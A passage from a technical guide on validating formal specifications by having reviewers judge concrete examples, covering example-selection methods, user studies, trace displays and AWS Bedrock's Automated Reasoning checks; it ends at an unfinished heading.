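By default, the solver's internal procedure determines the order in which examples appear. Macedo, Cunha and Guimarães observe in *Exploring Scenario Exploration* that this order follows no definable rule and that successive examples have little in common. The solver guarantees only that each example satisfies the query.

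The next table applies several alternatives to the faulty parental-leave rule, using only 11 and 12 months. In the approved case, a full-time employee with 12 months gets leave. Distance is the number of facts that differ from this case.

| Selection | Case returned | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's first answer | any of the seven allowed cases | by luck |
| Minimal | part-time, 11 months, refused | no |
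| Maximal | full-time, 12 months, gets leave | no |
| Allowed case nearest to the approved one | full-time, 11 months, gets leave; or part-time, 12 months, gets leave | yes |
| Allowed case farthest from the approved one | part-time, 11 months, refused | no |
| Forbidden case nearest to the approved one | full-time, 12 months, refused | no |

One small rule can't rank the methods, but it shows how a sensible choice can miss an error.

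#### Minimal examples

A minimal example contains nothing that could be left out. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) modifies the Alloy Analyzer, a widely used model finder, to show only minimal examples. Users can then add facts to an example and see what else has to change. Nelson and colleagues describe the extra computation as small.

Minimal examples are easy to read because everything in them is necessary, but they can omit the situations in which a rule applies. *CompoSAT* (Porncharoenwase, Nelson and Krishnamurthi) describes an email address book in which every name must have an entry. The only minimal example is an empty book, which has no names or entries to illustrate the rule.

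#### Nearest and farthest examples

Macedo and colleagues let users choose a target case and ask for the solution closest to it. They represent a case as a set of relations, such as who is whose mother. The distance between two cases is

Σ wᵣ × (number of entries of relation r that occur in only one of the cases),

where the sum runs over the relations and the user sets each weight wᵣ. The result is guaranteed to be at least as close to the target as any other solution, though several may tie.

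Their example concerns the family relationships of two men and two women. The rules forbid marriage to an ancestor but mistakenly allow marriage to a sibling. Ordinary search could take many steps to produce a married brother and sister. If changes to parenthood have weight 3 and changes to marriage have weight 1, the search keeps the family tree and varies who is married to whom, so it soon finds such a couple. The same method gives the largest possible example, which in this family also contains married siblings.

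Asking for the farthest solution quickly gives the reviewer a different kind of case, but the results can be hard to read. Dyer and colleagues used nearest and farthest examples successfully for the blobs. For a more complicated spaceflight specification, the farthest examples were dense and messy, and the nearest ones did not reliably vary in different ways. Dyer and colleagues chose the examples for that specification by hand.

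A nearest or farthest search takes more computation than an ordinary one because the solver has to optimise as well as find a solution. The documentation of Forge, a tool built on a modified version of Pardinus, describes the feature as experimental and advises against using it on temporal specifications. For those specifications, a team can write its own closeness condition, for example that two traces differ in only one state.

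#### Near misses

Bordeaux, another extension of Alloy, searches for a pair of cases, one allowed and one forbidden, that differ as little as possible. Such pairs help reveal specifications that are too strong. Suppose a rule says that exactly two managers must sign each large payment. An arbitrary forbidden case might have no signatures, which everyone would agree to forbid, but one close to an allowed case might have three, and a reviewer could object that the third does no harm.

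The search takes a lot of computation because the solver has to establish that no other pair is closer, which combines "there is" and "for every" in the same way that makes feasibility hard to check. A faster approximation is to take an approved case, change one fact at a time and evaluate the specification after each change. This finds every forbidden case that is one change away, but misses any that require more.

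The near miss in the parental-leave table does not expose the error because the rule is too weak and forbids only cases that the company also wants to forbid. Changing one fact at a time still helps if the team also keeps the changed cases that the rule allows. The two wrong cases in the "nearest" row are of this kind.

#### Covering the parts of the specification

CompoSAT chooses a set of examples that together show how a specification's constraints act. Its central idea is local necessity. A fact in an example is locally necessary if changing that fact alone would violate the specification.

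1. It collects as many satisfying examples as it can within a time limit.
2. For each one, it finds the locally necessary facts and the parts of the specification that force them.
3. It drops any reason that a more informative one already includes.
4. It computes the smallest set of examples that covers all the remaining reasons.

For the address book, Alloy produces 21 examples with up to three objects of each main type, and CompoSAT reduces them to two. Porncharoenwase and colleagues ran 30 searches on specifications from several fields. Covering all the reasons they found took between 1 and 19 examples, often a tiny fraction of the total. In 23 searches, minimal examples missed some reasons. CompoSAT guarantees coverage only for the examples it has processed, and nine searches reached a limit of one hour or four gigabytes of memory before processing every example.

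This method can reveal a rule that is too strong, even though it shows only satisfying examples. Suppose the address book's author wanted every alias to have an entry but meant to permit empty groups, and the rule wrongly requires entries for groups too. No allowed example will contain an empty group, and few people will notice the absence. But if the tool shows a group and adds that the rule requires its entry, the author can object. This added information amounts to a violating example in which the same group lacks the entry. Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *The Power of ‘‘Why’’ and ‘‘Why Not’’* that a single example shows what is possible and leaves users to guess what is necessary.

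Coverage is much weaker when a constraint is missing, as Porncharoenwase and colleagues acknowledge. The parental-leave rule shows why. Applied by hand, the method selects three cases:

| Case selected | Fact that the rule forces |
|---|---|
| full-time, 12 months, gets leave | leave |
| full-time, 11 months, refused | tenure below 12 months |
| part-time, 12 months, refused | part-time status |

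All three are correct. In each of the three cases that the company would reject, an unqualified employee gets leave, and changing any single fact would not violate the rule. No fact in these cases is locally necessary, so the method does not select for them.

### Asking what one part of a formula does

A reviewer may want to know why a specification includes a particular condition. In *Core Extraction and Non-Example Generation*, Seater (2004) answers this by finding cases whose verdict depends on that condition.

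In Seater's introductory example, you get wet if it rains while your window is open or broken, and you always close the window when it rains. To learn what the rule about closing the window does, one can search for a case that the full set of rules forbids but that is allowed once this rule is deleted. The solver returns a case in which it rains, the window is intact but open, and you get wet. Seater calls such a case a non-example. Deleting the rule and searching for any case in which you get wet is less useful, because the solver could return a broken window, which lets the rain in with or without the rule.

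Let M be the specification, T a part of it, and M − T the specification without T. Deleting T means replacing it with true if "and" joins it to the rest, and with false if "or" does. Every case then falls into one of four groups.

| | M − T allows it | M − T forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **M allows it** | T makes no difference | allowed only because of T |
| **M forbids it** | forbidden only because of T | T makes no difference |

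When T is a whole constraint Cᵢ, the single-constraint query finds exactly the cases forbidden only because of T. Seater's method extends that query to smaller parts, such as one condition inside a rule.

Deleting one part of a specification can allow new cases or rule out existing ones, but never both. In *Understanding Logical Models with Non-Examples*, Seater (2005) therefore sorts parts into those that restrain the specification, those that relax it, and those that have no effect. Two solver queries determine which kind a part is, and their solutions serve as illustrations.

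Without the tenure condition, the parental-leave rule says that every full-time employee is eligible. Adding the condition allows one more kind of case, in which the company refuses leave to a full-time employee with less than 12 months' tenure, and it forbids no cases. The condition therefore lets the company refuse leave to these employees but doesn't require it to. Anyone who thought the condition kept new employees from getting leave would see from these cases that the rule is wrong.

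This suggests a starting set for most reviews:

- one violating example for each constraint
- the four combinations for each "if" rule
- a pair of neighbouring cases for each threshold
- the allowed cases nearest to one that reviewers have approved

One case can often serve several purposes, so five cases cover the whole list for the parental-leave rule. Four show a full-time employee with 11 or 12 months who does or does not get leave, and the fifth shows a part-time employee with 12 months who gets it. A team that suspects a particular mistake can add a case on which the current rule and the suspected correction disagree. *Debugging Relational Declarative Models with Discriminating Examples* develops this approach for suspected errors near a boundary and for specifications suspected of being too strong or too weak.

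### How large the examples need to be

Alloy and similar tools search only for examples up to a given size, known as the scope. If three people can each trust any of the three, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of trust. With six people there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The work of solving tends to grow very quickly with the scope, even though solvers do not try every pattern.

People who use these tools rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most mistakes show up in some small case. Seater states this as an assumption, not a result. It is plausible for rules about how a few things relate to each other, since two siblings are enough to expose a missing rule about siblings. Reviewers can also judge an example with three people more easily than one with thirty.

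The assumption fails when a rule contains a number larger than the scope. Suppose that no team may have more than five members. Breaking this rule takes at least six people, so with a maximum of three the query for a violation has no solution, and the rule looks redundant. The scope should therefore exceed every count in the specification, and anyone who finds no example should try a larger scope before concluding that none exists. The scope should also be a maximum rather than an exact size, because raising a maximum keeps all the smaller cases, while requiring exactly four people excludes every case with three.

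#### Removing duplicates

If a rule does not mention anyone by name, swapping two people in an example gives another example with the same meaning. With six interchangeable people, one case can have up to 720 versions. Model finders add constraints that remove many, but not always all, of these duplicates, a technique known as symmetry breaking.

People in an example are interchangeable only if the specification treats them alike. If a rule gives a file's owner special rights, swapping the owner with a colleague may change the verdict, so both versions are worth seeing.

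Different traces can also describe the same behaviour. For example, a door that stays closed forever may appear as one closed state that repeats or as two identical closed states that repeat together. A tool should reduce both to the shorter form before showing them.

### When an example could never happen

A solver uses only the formulas it receives, so it may return an employee with 900 months of tenure or a lift that moves between floors instantly. Reviewers may reject such cases for a reason unrelated to the rule.

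A reviewer who says "that must not happen" wants the specification to forbid the case, while one who says "that cannot happen" has identified a background assumption that nobody wrote down. The assumption usually belongs in D or in the precondition, where it also keeps similar cases out of later searches. If the team mistakes it for a prohibition, they may add a clause that requires a program to prevent something outside its control.

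But assumptions can be wrong. Suppose a reviewer dismisses an example in which a former employee requests access, on the grounds that the company deletes old accounts. If deletion takes a day, the request can still happen, and adding the assumption to D would hide the case that matters. Before adding an assumption, the team should show a few of the cases it would exclude to someone who knows the system.

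Seater warns that an overly strong description of a system is more dangerous than an overly weak one. An overly weak description allows extra cases, which soon produce an absurd example that someone can correct, while an overly strong one leaves out cases and can hide a real fault. For the requirements a program must meet, weakness is the greater danger because it lets faulty programs pass. Reviewers should therefore pay most attention to what the system description forbids and what the requirements allow.

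Some implausible values, such as long tenures, are distracting but possible, so they don't justify an assumption. The team can limit tenure to 40 years for ordinary examples and run a separate search without the limit to check extreme values.

### Examples proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose cases, often more natural ones than a solver's. For parental leave, it might describe someone who worked for eight months, left, and returned for another six. A solver would never produce that case from the rule alone, because the rule represents tenure as a single number.

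A solver finds an example by making the specification true or false, so the verdict on that example is certain. An example from a model has no verdict until a program evaluates it, even if the model labels it "allowed". The team should discard the label, check that every field has a valid value, and then run the example against the specification. Evaluation is usually quick for a single access request or trace, but it may be slow or impossible when a clause refers to infinitely many values.

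The employee who returned cannot pass the second step as described, because the specification has no way to record a break in service. This is useful to discover because someone has to decide whether tenure means 6 months or 14. Until then, the result depends on how staff fill in the tenure field.

If a solver finds no violating example within the given scope, none exists there. A model's failure to find one doesn't prove that, because the model may have missed an example or may share a misreading with the draft, especially if the same model wrote both the draft and the examples.

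The two methods work well together. A model supplies a realistic employee, and the team uses a solver to find the allowed case and the forbidden case nearest to that employee. The solver keeps as many of the realistic details as it can, and the verdict on each case it returns is certain.

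## Presenting examples and recording judgments

Reviewers see each example as a drawing, a table or a sentence. What they notice depends on how many examples appear together, how the tool displays them and the question they have to answer. A few experiments have tested the number and kind of examples, but much of the advice on asking for judgments and recording them is based on reasoning alone.

### How many examples, and of which kind

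The most detailed evidence comes from Dyer and colleagues, whose rules about blobs at a meal appeared in the previous section. They recruited 848 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw examples labelled as allowed or forbidden by one hidden specification and tried to work out its four rules.

The first of the three specifications is the singing version already described. The second, the cooking version, has the same logic but replaces "sings to" with "is a parent of" and "eats" with "cooks". The third describes a spaceship's route between coloured stations, and its examples are larger and more complex.

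Twelve was the base number of examples because students on a formal-methods course had rarely looked at more than that. The seven displays were:

| Display | Allowed examples | Forbidden examples | On screen at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One allowed (the usual display) | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Three allowed | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Six allowed | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| One, mixed | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Three, mixed | 8 | 4 | 2 allowed, 1 forbidden |
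| Six, mixed | 8 | 4 | 4 allowed, 2 forbidden |
| Switchable | 12 | 4 | 2 allowed, 1 forbidden, with a button that turns the forbidden one into a similar allowed one |

After exploring the examples, participants classified eight new ones. Anyone who made a mistake looked at the original examples again and repeated the test once. Participants then had to pick the four real rules from a list of eight written in English. Dyer and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed no engagement, which left about 30 participants for each combination of display and specification.

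On the first classification test, the displays differed significantly for both blob specifications but not for space travel. On the repeat test, they differed significantly only for the singing version. On the test of rules, they did not differ significantly for any specification.

Showing three or six allowed examples at once made almost no difference compared with showing one. Forbidden examples helped more. The next table compares the usual display with the mixed display that also showed one example at a time.

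| Specification | Usual, first test | Mixed, first test | Usual, repeat | Mixed, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 69% | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Cooking | 69% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% | 77% | 76% |

Only the first-test gain for the cooking version was significant. The repeat scores are hard to compare because people with a perfect first score did not take the test again. For the two blob specifications, 17 people with the mixed display had a perfect first score, compared with two who had the usual display.

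For the singing version, people who used the switchable display did significantly worse on the repeat test than those with the usual display. For space travel, they had the best results of any group, but the differences between groups were not significant.

### What people do with a group of examples

Dyer and colleagues studied how people use forbidden examples by asking students to think aloud while doing the same tasks. The students had all used the Alloy model finder before. Six gave usable recordings, two for each of three displays. They typically guessed a rule from one example and then checked it against others of the opposite kind.

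Students who saw several examples together assumed that the group illustrated one rule. This was often untrue in the display with two allowed examples and one forbidden example, and the students looked for meaning in accidental differences. The two students with the switchable display found rules faster and with less frustration, because each switch changed only a few details.

The students also worked on a harder specification, a town with homes, workplaces, roads and bicycle paths. One student who saw single examples said of a forbidden one, "what could be wrong here? I'm at a loss." In a separate test of this specification, 29 crowd workers who saw the three-example mixed display did no better than chance. Adding forbidden examples is not enough when each one contains many details that might matter.

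These participants had to discover unknown rules, but a reviewer already knows the intent and judges cases against it. The experiment therefore measures how well people infer a specification from examples, not how often they catch a faulty one. Reviewers need forbidden examples anyway, to detect rules that are too strong. The think-aloud results suggest showing two examples side by side only if they differ in one relevant respect, and otherwise one at a time.

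### When a minimal example misleads

In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested minimal examples in a university course where students were specifying a memory manager. The manager frees a memory cell when no other cell refers to it, so it never frees cells that refer to each other in a ring. The students saw counterexamples containing such rings and had to write a rule that excluded rings of any length.

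One group saw only minimal counterexamples. The other saw only maximal ones, which contain as much as the size limit permits.

| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to Alloy's ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Excluded rings of every length | 3 | 2 |
| Excluded only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Wrote an irrelevant rule | 1 | 8 |

The minimal counterexamples drew attention to the shortest ring, a single cell that refers to itself. Three of the seven students who kept using these counterexamples excluded only that case. The maximal counterexamples also contained rings of two and three cells, but these were hard to see in Alloy's drawings. Alloy drew a ring of two cells as one line with an arrowhead at each end, while the self-references stood out as loops.

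The study doesn't show which of the two kinds of output is better, because few students finished with either and no group was assigned the ordinary output for comparison. The clearest result is the number of students who gave up. A reviewer judging a rule about rings should see the shortest ring and at least one ring of three cells.

#### Explanations of why a case is impossible

Danas and colleagues also tested two ways of explaining a specification's verdict: unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of conflicting statements, and provenance, which highlights the statements that force a particular fact in one example.

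The students received a specification that mistakenly kept a cat called Kitty Bacon out of a club meant for him and his connections. The club's definition included only his connections, and another rule prevented him from being his own friend. The right repair was to add him to the club's definition. Of the 28 students who saw a core, 22 (79%) chose this repair, as did 23 of the 35 (66%) who saw provenance. Six students in the provenance group and none in the core group chose to change the definition of "connections", which would have broken another part of the specification.

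The core also highlighted the rule about friendship, which didn't need changing. Danas and colleagues suspect that this extra information made students consider the specification as a whole.

Crowd workers gave the opposite result. They read two simpler specifications in English and had to name the rule that forbade a given situation. The table covers the 192 who had passed a training stage.

| Specification | Correct with a core | Correct with provenance |
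|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Both differences are significant, but the tasks differed from the students'. Fewer highlights make the responsible rule easier to find, but a good repair requires knowing what else depends on that rule. Even the better explanation often failed. For the address book, provenance highlighted only one rule, yet 46% of the workers who saw it blamed a different one.

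The training stage is worth copying. It added one rule at a time and asked workers to classify cases, including forbidden cases that broke only the newest rule. A review can begin with a few cases whose answers nobody would dispute, to check that reviewers understand the display.

### Fewer and smaller judgments

Like PICK, ARTEMIS is a tool for choosing between temporal-logic formulas, but it tries to make each trace simpler and each answer more informative. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps.

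1. A language model splits an English requirement into fragments and writes several versions of each in structured English, which has fixed fields and an exact translation into temporal logic.
2. The user confirms that the fragments neither lose nor add information.
3. For one fragment at a time, ARTEMIS shows a trace on which the versions disagree, and the user accepts or rejects it.
4. ARTEMIS discards every version that contradicts the answer, and continues until no trace can separate those that remain.
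5. It combines the surviving versions into one formula.

In Mendoza and colleagues' main example, an aircraft must pull up automatically when its sensors exceed a limit, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. The full formula involves five signals, but one fragment concerns only when the pull-up must happen. Its versions include "immediately", "at the next step" and "eventually". The user chooses between them by looking at traces of a single signal, which shows whether the aircraft is pulling up.

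#### Why the other signals can be left out

For each version of a fragment, ARTEMIS needs a short formula that uses only that fragment's signals. It gets one by finding a situation where the rest of the requirement no longer matters. For example, if nothing fails and the sensors exceed the limit only at step 1, the requirement "whenever the limit is exceeded without a failure, pull up at the next step" just means "pull up at step 2".

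Let Φᵢⱼ be the full formula that combines version j of the fragment with version i of everything else. The short formula pⱼ must satisfy

∀i ∃tᵢ ∀j (tᵢ → (pⱼ ↔ Φᵢⱼ)),

where tᵢ fixes the signals outside the fragment. In words, whatever the rest of the requirement turns out to be, there is a situation in which each short formula gives the same verdict as its full formula. If the user rejects a trace that pⱼ allows, then every full formula containing version j also allows something unwanted, and ARTEMIS can discard them all.

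This reasoning assumes that people judge a fragment as they would judge the same behaviour in context. Someone who sees only the pull-up signal may imagine that the pilot has already taken over, so the screen should state the situation in words.

#### Halving the candidates

If a tool compares candidates two at a time, an answer may remove only one of them, so 16 candidates can require 15 judgments. ARTEMIS looks for a trace t that maximises

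min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t).

Suppose the candidates are "respond by step 1" through "respond by step 16", and the intended deadline is step 6. If each example splits the remaining candidates evenly, each judgment removes half of them, so it takes four judgments to find the intended one (16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1).

| Judgment | The trace shows a response at | Remaining deadlines that allow it | Answer | Deadlines left |
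|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 9 | 9 to 16 | reject | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | step 5 | 5 to 8 | accept | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | step 7 | 7 and 8 | reject | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | step 6 | 6 | accept | 6 |

An even split doesn't always exist. If the candidates were "respond at exactly step 1", "respond at exactly step 2" and so on, every trace would fit at most one of them. Each rejection would remove a single candidate, so the worst case would again be 15 judgments.

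With halving, one wrong answer eliminates the right candidate, whereas PICK normally requires two votes against it. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%.

ARTEMIS also cannot detect when every candidate is wrong. Each trace it shows is allowed by at least one remaining candidate and forbidden by at least one other, so at least one candidate remains whatever the user answers. Teams using this method should therefore generate new examples from the final formula, including all its signals, and ask reviewers to judge them.

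#### What the evaluation measured

Mendoza and colleagues used 218 real requirements from five datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | a medical ventilator | 121 |
| Robotics | robots working with people in the nuclear industry | 46 |
| Thales | an indoor positioning system | 22 |
| LMCPS | aircraft control | 15 |
| DeepSTL | driving, robotics and electronics | 14 |

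They compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an earlier tool that uses each trace to distinguish between the two most likely candidates. Both tools received the same candidates, sometimes hundreds for one requirement.

| Measure | ARTEMIS | LTLTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces needed for one requirement | 11 | 93 |
| Average length of a trace, in steps | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Average time to generate traces | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
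| Longest time to generate traces | 41 minutes | 5 minutes |

On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than 10 candidates. The largest ratio for a single requirement was 10.83. LTLTalk's traces also had 1.4 times as many signals on average.

A program simulated the user by accepting or rejecting each trace according to an expert's formula, so the judgments had none of the misreadings or inconsistencies a person might introduce. The figures therefore count the judgments a perfect reviewer would need. They don't measure how long real reviewers would take or how often they would be right, and they exclude the work of confirming the fragments, which Mendoza and colleagues consider negligible.

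For 14% of the requirements, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added the experts' formulas to make sure the candidates always included a right one. Otherwise, ARTEMIS would have led the user to a wrong formula in those cases.

### Drawing a case so that people can judge it

Alloy's standard display draws each object as a box and each relation as an arrow, regardless of what either means. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. In one drawing of a tree, the display put the branches labeled "left" on the right and those labeled "right" on the left.

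They also examined 58 group projects from a formal-methods course. In 47, students had built a custom drawing, although this took programming skill and considerable effort. In 41, the position of objects carried meaning, as in a grid of squares for a board game. One student described the standard graphs as "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms", where an atom is one object in the example.

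Prasad and colleagues therefore designed Cope and Drag, a small language that adds a few instructions to the standard drawing. A user can place some objects to the left of others, group objects inside a shape or replace boxes with icons. Prasad and colleagues report that the resulting diagrams were more effective in experiments than the standard ones.

Custom drawings may fail without warning on unexpected cases. For example, a program that draws one piece on each square of a chessboard may hide the second piece when a faulty specification allows two. The team should test a drawing on deliberately wrong cases before using it in a review.

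#### Names and positions

Names affect how people judge a case. The singing and cooking versions in Dyer and colleagues' experiment had identical logic, but the share of people who classified a given test example correctly differed between them by 7 to 40 percentage points, even with the usual display. This is probably because people know that a person can't be their own ancestor, while two blobs could plausibly sing to each other.

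The display should use terms like "part-time employee" and "gets leave", not "Person2" and "flag = 1", so that the team can draw on what it already knows about the subject during the review, even though such knowledge is a nuisance in an experiment about hidden rules.

A stable layout can also lead people to infer rules that don't exist. Dyer and colleagues kept objects in similar places from one example to the next to make comparison easier. Fifty participants, a small share of the total, inferred rules from the placement, such as "The Blobs at the bottom cannot sing to the Blobs at the top." Objects should still stay in place between two examples that reviewers compare, but reviewers should be told on screen if position has no meaning.

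#### Traces

A trace can be a table with one row per signal and one column per step, like this violating trace for the lift from the previous section.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Call button | pressed | **not pressed** |
| Door | closed | closed |
| Lift | still | still |

The bold entry marks the only change. *Improving the Visualization of Alloy Instances* (Couto, Campos and colleagues, 2018) also focuses on making changes between successive states visible. Danas and colleagues cite research showing that people have trouble noticing changes across a sequence of images, which is a reason to put short traces on one page instead of making reviewers click through them. They also cite a finding that people performed worse when shown two representations of the same problem at once. That research was about reasoning with probabilities, but it suggests offering either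 a drawing or a table by default, not both.

Displays of large systems need a way to hide detail. *ModelWisdom* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows the states a model checker has explored as a graph. Users can fold away parts of the graph, and the tool colours the states that violate a property and links each one to that property. Clicking on a transition opens the line of the specification that produced it. Chen and colleagues demonstrate these features on an example but don't report a test with users. The features suit an engineer looking for the cause of a known violation. In a review, the colours should stay off until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

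#### Counterexamples that branch

Some properties concern what remains possible, and a single trace cannot always show that they fail. For example, a trace in which the lift never returns to the ground floor does not violate the property "the lift can always get back to the ground floor", because the lift might have been able to return but not done so. A counterexample has to show a state from which no continuation reaches the ground floor.

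Rensink (2026), in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, makes this visible by separating closed states from open ones. A state is closed if the drawing includes all its next states, and open if there may be others. In the lift example, the drawing could contain these states:

| State | At the ground floor? | Next states shown | All next states shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | no | Jammed | no |
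| Jammed | no | Locked | yes |
| Locked | no | Locked | yes |

The lift can go from Moving to Jammed. From there it can only become locked, and then it stays locked, so it never reaches the ground floor. If the drawing did not mark Jammed as closed, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that the drawing omitted a way out. Moving can remain open, because one path from Moving to Jammed is enough to show that the lift can fail to reach the ground floor.

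Rensink colours each part of the formula green where it holds, red where it fails and grey where the evidence does not include its value. A minimal drawing leaves many values out. For a property of the form "p until q", it may show a path of four states but not whether q was already true in the first. Rensink therefore proposes "natural" evidence, which also gives the values of p and q in every state before the end of the path. In the accompanying tool, users click on a state and a part of the formula to see the evidence for that part in that state.

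Rensink believes that natural evidence is easier to understand, but this is a design argument, not a result from users. The colours also need a legend, since a reviewer may take red to mean "wrong" when it only means that a statement is false in that state. For example, "the door is open" should be false while a lift is moving.

### Asking for the judgment

The table lists the main choices in setting up the questions, with the evidence for each.

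| Advice | Has a study tested it? |
|---|---|
| Include forbidden examples | Yes. They helped people infer rules, significantly so in one of three direct comparisons. |
| Pair each forbidden example with a similar allowed one | Partly. The switchable display did worse on one simple specification and seemed to help on harder ones. |
| Draw cases in the terms and layout of the subject | Partly. Experiments with Cope and Drag favoured it over standard drawings. |
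| Keep unchanged objects in the same place | No. Dyer and colleagues did this throughout but did not compare it with a changing layout. |
| Offer "unsure" as an answer | No. PICK includes it, but its experiments did not compare versions with and without it. |
| Record a reason for each answer | No. Dyer and colleagues asked for reasons but did not test their effect. |
| Ask for the reviewer's verdict before revealing the specification's | No. None of the experiments described here compared the two orders. |

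A suitable question for reviewers is "Should this be possible?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". Without "unsure", a reviewer who doesn't know has to guess, and the team will later treat the guess as part of the intent. An "unsure" answer may also mean that nobody has decided what should happen. Each "unsure" answer needs a named person to resolve it, or it will remain a gap in the review.

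Reasons are worth recording because a reviewer who answers "no" may object to the outcome, have misread the drawing or believe that the situation cannot arise. In Dyer and colleagues' classification test, participants who answered "yes" went straight to the next example, while those who answered "no" had to fill in a box. In a review, this difference could encourage approval because approving takes less work. Asking for a brief reason after either answer avoids the imbalance and may expose a "yes" based on a misunderstanding.

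The specification's verdict could influence a reviewer's answer, which is a reason to hide it. People already tended to approve faulty specifications in the capture-the-flag study, and an "allowed" label may make approval even more likely. A red background, the heading "counterexample", or an order that puts all the allowed cases first can also reveal the verdict. Dyer and colleagues used green and red backgrounds because their participants were learning from labelled examples, but a reviewer should see neutral colours and a mixed order.

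After the reviewer has answered, the tool can reveal the specification's verdict and highlight the rules behind it. Reviewers may then correct a misreading, but the record should keep both answers. Otherwise, nobody can tell an error that the reviewer found independently from an opinion that changed after seeing the verdict. For the faulty parental-leave rule, three entries might look like this:

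| Case | First answer to "Should this be possible?" | Reason | Specification's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 12 months, refused leave | no | "She qualifies." | forbids | agreement |
| Part-time, 12 months, gets leave | no | "Only full-time staff qualify." | allows | too weak |
| Worked 8 months, left, returned for 6, gets leave | unsure | "Does the earlier period count?" | none: it cannot represent the break | ask the personnel manager |

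Each entry also needs the reviewer's name, the version of the specification and a screenshot, so that anyone who later doubts an answer can see what the reviewer was judging.

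## Turning judged examples into tests and repairs

A reviewer's judgment of an example can show that the specification needs a repair, and it gives the team a test that every later version must pass.

### A deployed case: Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for building applications on language models. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a formal policy, such as one on who qualifies for parental leave. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* says the service translates a source document, such as a staff handbook, into logical rules and a list of variables with their types. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents for finance, traces the method to research by Bayless and colleagues, in which a language model writes each rule both as a formula and in English.

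The company then reviews the policy by judging scenarios, which here are concrete cases that the rules allow.

1. The service generates scenarios and puts those most likely to be wrong first.
2. A reviewer looks at the values in a scenario and decides whether it should be possible.
3. A thumbs-up saves the scenario as a test, which later fails if a changed policy makes the case impossible.
4. After a thumbs-down, the reviewer explains the objection in English, and the service tries to work out rule changes that would exclude the scenario.
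5. A person reviews the proposed changes before accepting them.

The example in the manual is a full-time employee with 3 months of tenure who is eligible for leave. The faulty "implies" rule from the first section allows this case. A reviewer would reject the case and explain that leave requires at least 12 months of tenure, and the service would look for a rule with that requirement.

The rules allow every scenario, so a scenario can show reviewers only that the policy allows too much. Suppose the company lets employees split their leave into two periods, but the policy forbids it. No scenario will show split leave, so reviewing scenarios won't reveal the mistake. The team has to test such cases itself with the service's second kind of test, which consists of a question, a chatbot's answer and the result the team expects.

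The manual describes saving a test only for approved scenarios, but these question-and-answer tests can also record rejections. For the case above, the question could be "I work full-time and started three months ago. Can I take parental leave?" and the answer "Yes", with "invalid" as the expected result.

#### What the results mean

In such a test, several language models translate the question and answer into the policy's variables, and a solver compares the translation with the rules. In the table, R stands for the rules, P for the facts about the employee, and C for the claim in the answer. The examples assume the parental-leave policy the company intended.

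| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | R and P imply C | "I'm full-time and have been here two years." "You qualify." |
| Invalid | R and P imply that C is false | "I'm full-time and have been here three months." "You qualify." |
| Satisfiable | given R and P, C could be true or false | "I've been here two years." "You qualify." |
| Impossible | P contradicts itself or R, or the rules in R conflict | "I'm full-time and also part-time." |
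| Translation ambiguous | the models disagree about the translation | "I've worked here on and off for two years." |
| Too complex | the service cannot process the text within its time limit | a long answer about many rules at once |
| No translations | the policy has no variables for the subject | a question about parking |

Under the faulty "implies" rule, the second example would return "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", because that rule doesn't determine whether someone with three months of tenure is granted leave. AWS says "satisfiable" typically means the answer leaves out a requirement. But if the question states every relevant fact, as it does here, the gap is probably in the policy.

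A test can pass for the wrong reason in two ways. If an answer contains several claims, the service reports the worst result among them, so a test that expects "invalid" may pass because of an error other than the one the team intended to test. Putting one claim in each test avoids this. A "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that the models translated, so someone should check the list of parts they left out.

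#### Rule errors and translation errors

A test can fail because a rule is wrong or because the models mistranslated the text. If they turn "2 years" into a tenure of 2 months, a correct rule will deny leave to a qualified employee. The fix is to state in the variable's description that tenure is in months. Lowering the threshold to 2 months instead would make the test pass but break the policy. AWS therefore advises users to check the translation before looking at the rules. It also recommends reviewing scenarios first, because they contain values instead of sentences and so test only the rules.

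In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced automatic repairs for both kinds of error. One workflow identifies the changes a policy needs to pass its tests, using one to five source documents for context, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyIterativeRefinementContent*. The other rewrites variable descriptions and types so that the models disagree less often. Users approve every change before it takes effect, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*.

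Approving a clearer description can also mean deciding policy. For example, a description that tells the models to add up all the months an employee has worked would settle the open question of whether earlier periods count, so the person who approves it needs the authority to decide who gets leave.

#### AWS's accuracy figure

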